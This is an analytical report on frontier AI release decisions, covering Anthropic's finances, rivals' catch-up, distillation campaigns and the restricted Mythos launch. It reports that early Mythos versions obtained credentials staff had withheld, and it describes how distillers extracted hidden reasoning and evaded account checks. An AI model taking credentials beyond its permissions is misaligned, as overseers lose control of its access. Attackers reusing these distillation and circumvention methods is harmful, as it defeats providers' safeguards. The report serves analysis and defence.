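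Anthropic estimates that price reductions and contractual discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown about 52% instead of 47%, assuming customers had used just as much. That difference is a small part of the fall in growth from 144%. The broker research behind 中财网's report attributes most of the slowdown to price cuts and puts their effect at almost $40 billion a year, or $10 billion a quarter. But Anthropic made its large cut to the charge for already processed material only in September and didn't lower Fable's basic rates until November, so the cuts can't have had an effect of that size in the third quarter, whatever they cost later.

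Anthropic regained much of its share on OpenRouter partly by charging less. Customers used 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens a day in October as in the third quarter, according to the same research, but Sacra's estimates imply that revenue rose by only about 18%. A company that delayed a release and then had to cut prices to win customers back would earn less on each later sale, in addition to losing sales during the delay.

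A developer with good distribution can sell a model that isn't the best. OpenAI has built Codex into ChatGPT, which more than a billion people use each week, and Google can put Gemini into its search engine, office software and phones. Anthropic sells through cloud platforms and consulting firms, and Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. These arrangements may keep some customers from leaving when a developer delays a release, though the cloud platforms can also sell competing models.

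An AI company can also lose customers by entering their market. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began competing with it through Claude for Legal. A better model from Anthropic would not have removed that conflict.

A shortage of computing capacity can also limit how much a new model earns. Anthropic may have run short again in November, when response delays on some requests rose sharply, which the brokers took as a sign that its chips were nearly all in use. A company in that position can earn more from a new model only by raising revenue per chip, for example by charging more or running the model more efficiently. Delaying the release until it has more capacity may then lose it little revenue, because the older model already keeps the chips busy.

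No public data separate these causes cleanly. The strongest evidence that quality matters comes from OpenRouter, where customers moved to Astra within days, but switching is also easiest there. Anthropic's total quarterly revenue still rose by billions of dollars while its rival was gaining. For a short delay, a revenue lift of 5% to 20% therefore seems a more sensible assumption than 80%, the share of sales that recent models might account for.

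### Why computing commitments raise the cost of waiting

Anthropic has agreed to buy or lease about $895 billion of goods and services, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. This total includes leases and other deals on top of the $475 billion of cloud commitments. About half of the $895 billion is due before 2031. In the 12 months after September 2026, $69.8 billion is due, or $1.34 billion a week, which is slightly more than Anthropic's weekly revenue in the third quarter.

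Much less of Anthropic's income is fixed. At the end of September, customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of services that the company had not yet recorded as revenue, less than one quarter's sales. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it could afford a short delay. But to meet its commitments in the long run, it needs customers to keep buying more.

When Anthropic has to pay for its chips regardless of sales, delaying a release saves little of the cost of serving customers, so almost all the lost revenue comes out of profit. In the third quarter, Anthropic had an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion, a margin of 15%. Losing $1.6 billion of sales in a quarter like that, with no savings on costs, would reduce profit by roughly 60%.

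Adjusted profit leaves out employees' share-based pay and some charitable charges. Including these, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It attributed the loss mainly to $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations and to $5 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments, which was significantly more expensive than computing under its multiyear deals. Multiyear contracts therefore make each unit of computing cheaper, but they leave the company with a larger bill if it holds a model back.

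Some of the spending is easier to cut than the rest. Anthropic can let short-term deals lapse, and its contracts with SpaceX can be cancelled with 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors. But 90 days is longer than a six-week delay, so cancelling would save little unless the company had planned the delay well in advance. It could use the spare chips for research instead, but that would bring in no immediate revenue.

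Anthropic's prospectus covers the commercial risk of caution as well as legal and political risks. Sacra lists stronger safeguards as a risk for the company because they can limit how it deploys models or delay their release. In the amended filing, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" reach a level of AI-driven progress defined in its own safety policy, which could trigger extra safety rules. A rival without such rules could keep selling while Anthropic met them. Mowshowitz takes the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down alone, because it thinks any slowdown has to cover the whole industry.

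## How quickly do rivals catch up, and does a release help them?

The chance that a rival releases a comparable model during a delay depends on how long leads last and on how much rivals learn from the leader's model once they can use it.

### How long leads last

Among the big American developers, a model rarely leads for more than a few months. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index by four points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By 7 June, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was about one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on MEO Advisors' leaderboard. Google returned to first place in late October with Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). It held the lead for about a month at most before Anthropic took it back with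 Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. Google released Gemini 4 Neon in mid-November, but it scored only slightly higher than Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

A company can stay ahead longer than any one of its models. Anthropic led the index in early June, in July and at the start of September, each time with a different model.

Leads over developers of open-weight models last longer. Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October the research group Epoch AI had reported a wider gap in cybersecurity in *Open-weight models*. The strongest open-weight model on its index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored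 as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

These estimates differ partly because they cover different skills. Raschka used Artificial Analysis' scores for general ability, and Epoch AI's own figure for general ability is close to his. In May, Epoch AI found that since January, open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months. But they trailed by about seven months on its test of spatial reasoning, which uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

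The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen, so public scores probably make the followers look closer than they are.

Both estimates are also backward-looking, because they measure how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. A company choosing a release date would rather know how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, a distinction scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Estimating that time requires a forecast of the follower's chips, staff and methods.

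Finally, the estimates compare release dates, but companies wait different lengths of time before releasing a finished model. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert guesses that Z.ai needs only days, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months and very likely have far better models in-house. If a leader finished its model two months before releasing it, a follower three months behind by release date would really be about five months behind.

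The gap between open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity has been shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In May 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Amodei's estimate covered only hacking, so K3's release did not disprove it. Moonshot also admitted to a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese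 AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. They can also use a rival's model as the teacher if they can access it.

The student's developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts for the skill it wants, such as fixing software, and saves the answers. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says Alibaba added the same instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering.

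Next, the developer throws out bad answers. It can run code to see whether it works, check mathematical results against known solutions, or have a strong model grade the rest. Anthropic says Z.ai, which is called Zhipu in China, passed captured reasoning back through Claude to clean it in 770,609 exchanges over ten days.

The student then trains on the answers that remain. At each position in an answer, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters to make the teacher's token more likely. Training minimises the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt, yₜ is the teacher's token at position t, and p is the probability the student gives it. A developer can also let the student attempt a task, have the teacher score the attempts, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

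Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at how much of a teacher model's ability a student model gains. In one example, the teacher is DeepSeek's R1 and the students are several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. The smallest student did much better on MATH, an easier mathematics test, scoring 83.9% against R1's 97.3%. On GPQA, which tests advanced science, it scored 33.8% against R1's 71.5%.

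From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can let a developer reach broadly similar ability with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. Distillation does not take much data either. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

Some things transfer poorly from teacher to student. Small students tend to be weaker at recalling facts, and may do well on the tests their developer had in mind but worse on others. A developer that wants a model to reason well across many kinds of task probably still has to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic also says that the student does not inherit the teacher's safeguards. In its experiments, a student could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the teacher's answers contained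 little about those subjects.

### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was distilling American models and had found new ways to hide it, according to Taipei Times (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and the model's reply.

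Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is the clearest reported case of a release giving a rival new material almost at once.

Anthropic told US senators in June that people linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, Reuters reported. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers. It did not give separate counts that month for two of them, MiniMax and SenseTime. Anthropic said MiniMax had set up an access service through a shell company and SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

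| Developer | Exchanges Anthropic reported in February | Exchanges Anthropic reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
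| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

The counts cover different periods, so they do not show who distilled most intensively. Some exchanges also served purposes besides training. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot's customers received Claude's replies believing they came from Kimi.

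In July, Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, made the more specific accusation that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Moonshot had little time to do so, because Fable 5 went on general sale in June and was unavailable for part of that month under US export controls, and Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. Most of the forwarded Moonshot requests that Anthropic described in September went to its Opus models.

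China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said the United States had no evidence and was applying a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain their quality. In September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique and threatened countermeasures, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters, and the three companies accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story.

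Outsiders cannot easily check how much the accused developers gained. They would have to train the same model with and without Claude's answers, and only the developers have the model and the data. Anthropic can tell from its logs how much text a rival collected, but not how much better the rival's model became. It also has a stake in the answer, since it has long supported export controls and says Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models.

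Qwen3.7 Max, one of the Alibaba models that Anthropic says benefited from distillation, scored 56.6 on MEO Advisors' June leaderboard, close to Claude Opus 4.7's 57.3. Distillation that worked well would probably produce a score this close, but Alibaba might have achieved it on its own.

Lambert does not think distillation is the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and says it improved the model only by extending the later stages of training, with more tasks, more varied practice environments and more computing. A developer cannot get those environments, or the systems to run them, just by copying a rival's answers. But Anthropic said in its September report that Z.ai also used Claude to write training tasks, solutions and tests. This weakens the argument somewhat, because Claude may have helped with the work that Lambert credits for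 Z.ai's progress.

### What rivals learn without distillation

Knowing that something is possible can be enough to make a rival try it. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several developers produced their own within months, some with several times less computing power. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, even though little about it was public. Both examples come from Epoch AI, which still doubts that copying ideas can make up for having a tenth as much computing power.

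A company can reveal that something is possible without releasing the model, as Anthropic did by announcing what Mythos Preview could do.

Published research helps rivals too. OpenAI built on Google's transformer paper, and DeepSeek has since published methods for making models cheaper to train and run. Leading companies may gain as much from open papers as the companies trailing them do, because they have more computing power to test new ideas.

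People carry knowledge between companies when they change jobs. Epoch AI mentions researchers who left OpenAI for Mistral, a smaller French developer, but says others move in the opposite direction. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs, which should help the two companies keep staff. Holding back a model can make it harder to retain them, as Google found with LaMDA.

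Competitors can also learn by using the product as customers. They see which tasks it handles, where it fails and what people will pay for, and published scores show them where they are behind. Lambert says many companies buy training data for benchmarks where they trail. He reports that American data suppliers also sell to Chinese developers and may be selling them some of the same practice environments that American companies use. These sales would continue even if the leader did not release its best model.

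### Defences and what they cost customers

A developer can make its model's answers less useful for training rival models by hiding the reasoning behind them. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, and its API returns a coded reference to the full version. Hiding the reasoning also leaves honest customers with less information about why an agent made a mistake. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek got around the protection by saving the reference, opening a new session and getting Claude to turn it back into the full reasoning. Lambert finds it odd that American companies have been slow to fix such weaknesses while asking the government for help.

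With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a long conversation. Attackers edit this material to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. But a legitimate program might edit it too, for instance to save money by removing old messages.

Account checks make access harder for honest customers. Anthropic can ask suspicious users to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. It has tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, so some customers with little money and few staff face the most paperwork. Professional resellers are better prepared to get through the checks. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes intermediaries who forge identity documents and, if that fails, recruit real people in low-income countries to pass the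 checks in person. Chinese users can buy access this way for 70% to 90% below the official price. The resellers keep their prices low partly by selling records of users' conversations, which developers can then use for distillation.

Terms of use are easy to write and give a company grounds to close an account or complain to a government, but they do not stop a rival that uses false names. Anthropic also refuses to sell Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so it gives up every honest customer there too.

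Restricted access has the strongest record so far. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, although it can report only the attempts it notices. Restricted access also has the biggest drawback, because customers without approval cannot use the model at all.

Ordinary safeguards against misuse can also hinder distillation. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to distil Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled its results. It then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which its staff thought had weaker safeguards. One company's safeguards may therefore do little to slow a rival while other strong models are easier to distil.

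### Why developers that are behind publish weights

A developer with the best model can charge a high price for access. Publishing the weights would let other companies sell the same model and let rivals study and adapt it without an account. A developer that is behind gives up less revenue by publishing and may gain users it could not otherwise reach. Customers can run an open-weight model on their own machines and keep their data there. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

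Many Chinese developers fit this description. US export controls limited their supply of advanced chips from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, says open-weight models quickly became central as Chinese companies rushed to respond to ChatGPT. A company with few chips can also publish its weights and let others do much of the work of serving customers. DeepSeek's success with R1 then encouraged imitators, and Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models.

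Meta, by contrast, moved towards closed releases. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models would benefit from outside scrutiny and other developers' improvements. Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark closed, though it said it planned to offer open versions eventually. It was not in the lead at the time, so its rank alone can't explain the change. Alibaba is a better example of a company becoming more closed as its models improve. Epoch AI saw signs in April that Alibaba was moving further towards closed releases, and by June its Qwen3.7 Max ranked sixth on MEO Advisors' leaderboard.

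A leading company can give away a weaker model and keep charging for its best. OpenAI was among the leaders when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model scored in the low 30s on a general intelligence index, according to Aigazine, and was well behind the models OpenAI sold.

Z.ai fits the pattern less well. Its GLM-5.3 model, announced in August, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, and beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai first gave access to its coding subscribers and selected security partners, and held back the weights while it finished its safety work. Being close to the frontier led Z.ai to delay publishing the weights, but they were public by October. It may have published them because it reportedly earns much of its money by installing models on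 customers' own computers.

### How much catching up would happen anyway

The companies at the very top would do most of their catching up even without a rival's release. Epoch AI estimates that a company that learned a new method on the day of a release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon within weeks, so Anthropic must have done most of the work on it before Google's model came out.

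Developers further behind depend more on public releases, because they can distil only the models they can access. But if one company holds back its best model, they can still use the models its competitors sell. They can also learn from published research, new staff and their own experiments.

Cybersecurity offers a rough test of whether a release helps rivals. Anthropic restricted its Mythos models and saw no attempts to distil them, and open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. Restriction may have contributed to this gap, but open-weight models trailed by a similar amount in furniture assembly, where no company was restricting access for safety reasons. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that limiting hacking skills to trusted users was no longer possible. That was probably premature, since the US government's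 testing centre, CAISI, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

Suppose a share s of a follower's progress has to wait until the leader releases its model, while the rest continues regardless. A delay of D weeks then shortens the leader's head start by (1 − s) × D weeks. If s is a quarter, a six-week delay shortens the head start by four and a half weeks, about a third of a three-month lead. If s is a half, the same delay shortens it by three weeks.

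Nobody has measured s. It is probably close to zero for the other leading companies and well under a half for the best Chinese developers, given how much reinforcement learning they do themselves and how many other models they can distil. It could be higher for a small developer that relies on copying. A release can also make rivals hurry, which is the acceleration risk OpenAI considered before launching GPT-4, but rivals keep working even if a company holds its model back. Lambert thinks Chinese developers already benefit when American companies wait, because they keep improving their own models while the Americans spend months testing.

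## Why did Anthropic restrict Claude Mythos to selected organisations?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but limited access to about 50 organisations, which could use it only for cybersecurity. On 9 June, the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and gave approved organisations a less restricted version called Mythos 5.

### What the first users got

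Anthropic ran the early access through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft; the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom; the security and networking companies Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; Apple; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software joined them. The price was $25 per million tokens they sent and $125 per million tokens the model wrote, five times that of Claude Opus 4.6, previously Anthropic's strongest model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits towards these fees and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

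The $100 million in credits would cover about 5,000 searches the size of the one that found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. That search took 1,000 runs and cost about $20,000 in computing, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*.

Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 depended on the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's abilities and safety tests, says Mythos Preview scored 83% on the hacking test CyberGym and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. When the models had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded 72% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 1%. But the test left out some of Firefox's defences, and nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla has since fixed. Without those two flaws, Mythos Preview mostly got only part of the way to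 a working attack.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, including a simulated attack on a company network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model had finished it before, and the next best, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

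Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and published its progress in dealing with the results.

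| Serious flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers (some without a prior check) | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

These figures partly answer Schneier's complaint that outsiders could not tell how often the model raised false alarms. About 9% of the flaws that people checked were not real, and another 28% were less serious than the model had estimated.

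### A head start for defenders

Anthropic said it restricted Claude Mythos because the same skills help people who protect software and people who attack it. It expected other companies to build similar models soon, perhaps without safeguards, and wanted the organisations behind the most important software to fix its flaws first. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biggest worry in testing was that the model could turn flaws into complete working attacks, as well as find them.

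Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction. The policy, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic writes that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic assessed the model under the policy and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It thought the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

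Anthropic chose to restrict the model and could lift the restriction at any time. It also decided when its safeguards were strong enough for a general release. On 2 June, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet built good enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that had. A week later, it said its safeguards were ready and released Fable 5.

Anthropic may have changed its mind about how precise the safeguards had to be. In the 2 June post, it said the difficulty was making them strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to avoid blocking legitimate work. The safeguards it released a week later were strong but much less precise. They covered most questions about biology and chemistry, and Anthropic said it had accepted overly broad filters to release the model sooner. This makes the two statements easier to reconcile, but it also means Anthropic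 could probably have released a heavily filtered model somewhat earlier if it had accepted the same compromise.

The second safety concern was the model's own behaviour. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far but thought it probably posed the greatest risk from misbehaviour, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it goes wrong. During internal use, early versions sometimes obtained passwords and other credentials that staff had withheld from them. Understanding AI suggests that Anthropic may have worried about similar accidents among ordinary customers, who often let coding agents work directly on their computers. Security teams at large organisations are better able to contain a model, but Anthropic still told them not to use it where a reckless action could do harm that was hard to undo.

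The nine weeks between the April announcement and Fable 5's release gave defenders little time to fix software. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws reported to them. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. Software companies conventionally allow 90 days before publishing a flaw, so one found on the day of the announcement could still have been secret and unfixed when Fable 5 came out. But Fable 5's filters blocked hacking, so defenders kept their advantage as long as the filters worked and no rival released an equally skilled model without such filters.

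### Whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger

After Fable 5 came out, the AI critic Marcus pointed out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the world had not ended and that Anthropic had simply added some guardrails and released the model. The lack of a disaster is weak evidence, because only approved organisations had been able to use the model without those guardrails.

Other critics questioned whether Mythos Preview was much better than cheaper models. The startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, tried Mythos Preview on code that other AI tools had already searched. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than the earlier tools had.

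Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathers the public evidence for both cases. Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, though the 90% range was wide, at three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Epoch AI could not tell whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also greatly increased spending on searching for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same money. Mythos Preview's advantage here may be more that it saves people time, by raising fewer false alarms and identifying more accurately which flaws matter.

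The critics are therefore right that finding 10,000 flaws does not prove the model was exceptional. Their examples do less to weaken the case for Anthropic's decision, because they concern finding flaws, and Anthropic was most worried about the attacks the model could build from those flaws. Recognising a flaw that someone else has found is also easier than discovering it. Curl was an unusually hard test because several tools had already checked its code.

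Some of the disagreement arose because people were discussing different versions of the model. Early comparisons used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview, which performed about as well as GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave its partners a stronger version. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the institute's company-network simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and was the first model to finish a second, harder simulation.

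### Other possible motives

Anthropic also had commercial reasons to hold back Mythos Preview, the most plausible being that it did not have enough chips. A draft announcement that leaked before the launch described the model as "very expensive for us to serve". Anthropic already could not meet demand for its existing models, and its annualised revenue had risen from $14 billion in mid-February to $30 billion in early April. Understanding AI concluded that Anthropic probably could not have offered the model widely.

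A shortage of chips would explain the high price and the small number of users, but not why those users could do only security work. Anthropic could have sold the model to anyone willing to pay enough. It rationed Fable 5 in roughly that way in June, when it planned to charge subscribers for it after the first two weeks. A company trying only to save chips also seems unlikely to have given away up to $100 million of use.

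The timing of the June release fits both explanations. Between April and June, Anthropic improved its safeguards, but it also cut the price of its Mythos-class models by 60%, which suggests they had become cheaper to run, and agreed to take over SpaceX's data centre.

The shortage also reduced the sales Anthropic lost by restricting Mythos Preview. The company's second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion. If a general release would have raised sales by 5% to 20%, nine weeks without one cost Anthropic between $0.4 billion and $1.6 billion. The real loss was probably smaller, because Anthropic had few spare chips to run such an expensive model and customers were using the rest to run older models.

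Anthropic may also have wanted to stop rivals from using the model's answers for distillation, but this seems more like a welcome side effect of the restriction than the main reason for it. Anthropic certainly cared about distillation, because Fable 5's filters look for it as well as for hacking. Fable 5 also gives weaker answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*. But Google and Microsoft would have been odd choices as partners if the main aim had been protection from rivals. Their contracts limited them to security work, which reduced what they could learn but didn't remove the risk. Anthropic then put Fable 5 on general sale while distillation was still a threat.

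The partner list also included valuable customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their cloud platforms, and JPMorganChase is a client any AI company would want. Working closely with these companies could bring Anthropic more business later, and the credits were a cheap way to encourage that, since $100 million was little more than a day's sales at April's rate of revenue. But the same companies run or build much of the software that other people depend on, so they would have been on the list for security reasons anyway.

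The second group of partners fits the security explanation better. In June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to Mythos, including some in power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Some of the new partners were non-profits that maintain shared software and had little to spend on AI.

The last suggestion is that Anthropic wanted publicity before selling shares. Marcus noted that the company's valuation jumped after it called the model too dangerous to release. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* reports that Anthropic filed confidentially for a share sale just over a week before Fable 5 came out. The filing came about eight weeks after the Mythos announcement, and companies spend months preparing such filings, so Anthropic was probably already planning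 the sale in April. *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, from the business newsletter Stratechery, expresses sympathy for people who regard the company's warnings as scaremongering for marketing purposes, although its author found Fable extremely impressive.

Publicity is a better explanation for the announcement than for the restriction. A general release would also have brought Anthropic plenty of attention, along with more revenue to show investors. News of the model had leaked before the launch, so Anthropic could no longer realistically keep it quiet. AISI, which had nothing to gain from the share sale, found that the model was a real advance. Anthropic probably did benefit from the attention, but the evidence that it restricted the model for that purpose is mostly the timing.

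The evidence supports Anthropic's stated reason fairly well, because only security explains both the choice of partners and the limit on what they could do. The shortage of chips probably influenced how many organisations Anthropic admitted and when it felt able to release Fable 5. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic restricted a model when it had plenty of chips and was losing customers to a rival.

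### How OpenAI responded

A week after Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI expanded Trusted Access for Cyber, its own programme for security work, with a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. The developer and blogger Willison (2026) described the model as OpenAI's apparent answer to Mythos. OpenAI had started the programme in February, before the Mythos announcement, so only the expansion can have been a response.

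OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, far more than Anthropic had. People could join by proving their identity, for instance with a photo of a government ID. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rejected the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and favoured clear criteria and automatic checks. Yet OpenAI also began by offering GPT-5.4-Cyber only to security companies, organisations and researchers it had vetted.

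OpenAI reserved for approved users only GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. GPT-5.4 itself was already on general sale, so anyone could still use the model's general abilities. Anthropic had withheld all of Claude Mythos from general release, including abilities in writing and office work that had nothing to do with hacking.

OpenAI used the same approach for its next model, GPT-5.5, which it released to the public in late April, a little over two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards, verified defenders get fewer refusals, and a small group can use GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as authorised attacks on a client's systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5,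 not to be much more capable.

Within weeks, the public could therefore buy a model nearly as capable as Mythos Preview, though it had safeguards and was worse at building attacks. Project Glasswing gave defenders almost no time with abilities at GPT-5.5's level before the public had them too.

Similar abilities took longer to become available without a company controlling access. Anthropic predicted in June that many other developers would have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose weights were public by October, scored slightly higher on CyberGym than Mythos Preview had in April, so on this one test defenders had about six months before an openly available model matched Mythos Preview. But Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym has become too easy to distinguish between the best models, so GLM-5.3 may still have been well behind at building attacks.

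### One model under two names

Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model at the same price but with different filters.

Fable 5's filters are separate AI systems, called classifiers, that check each request for hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation. Anthropic said the classifiers passed a request to the older Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the other sessions, customers got nearly the same performance as Mythos 5's users.

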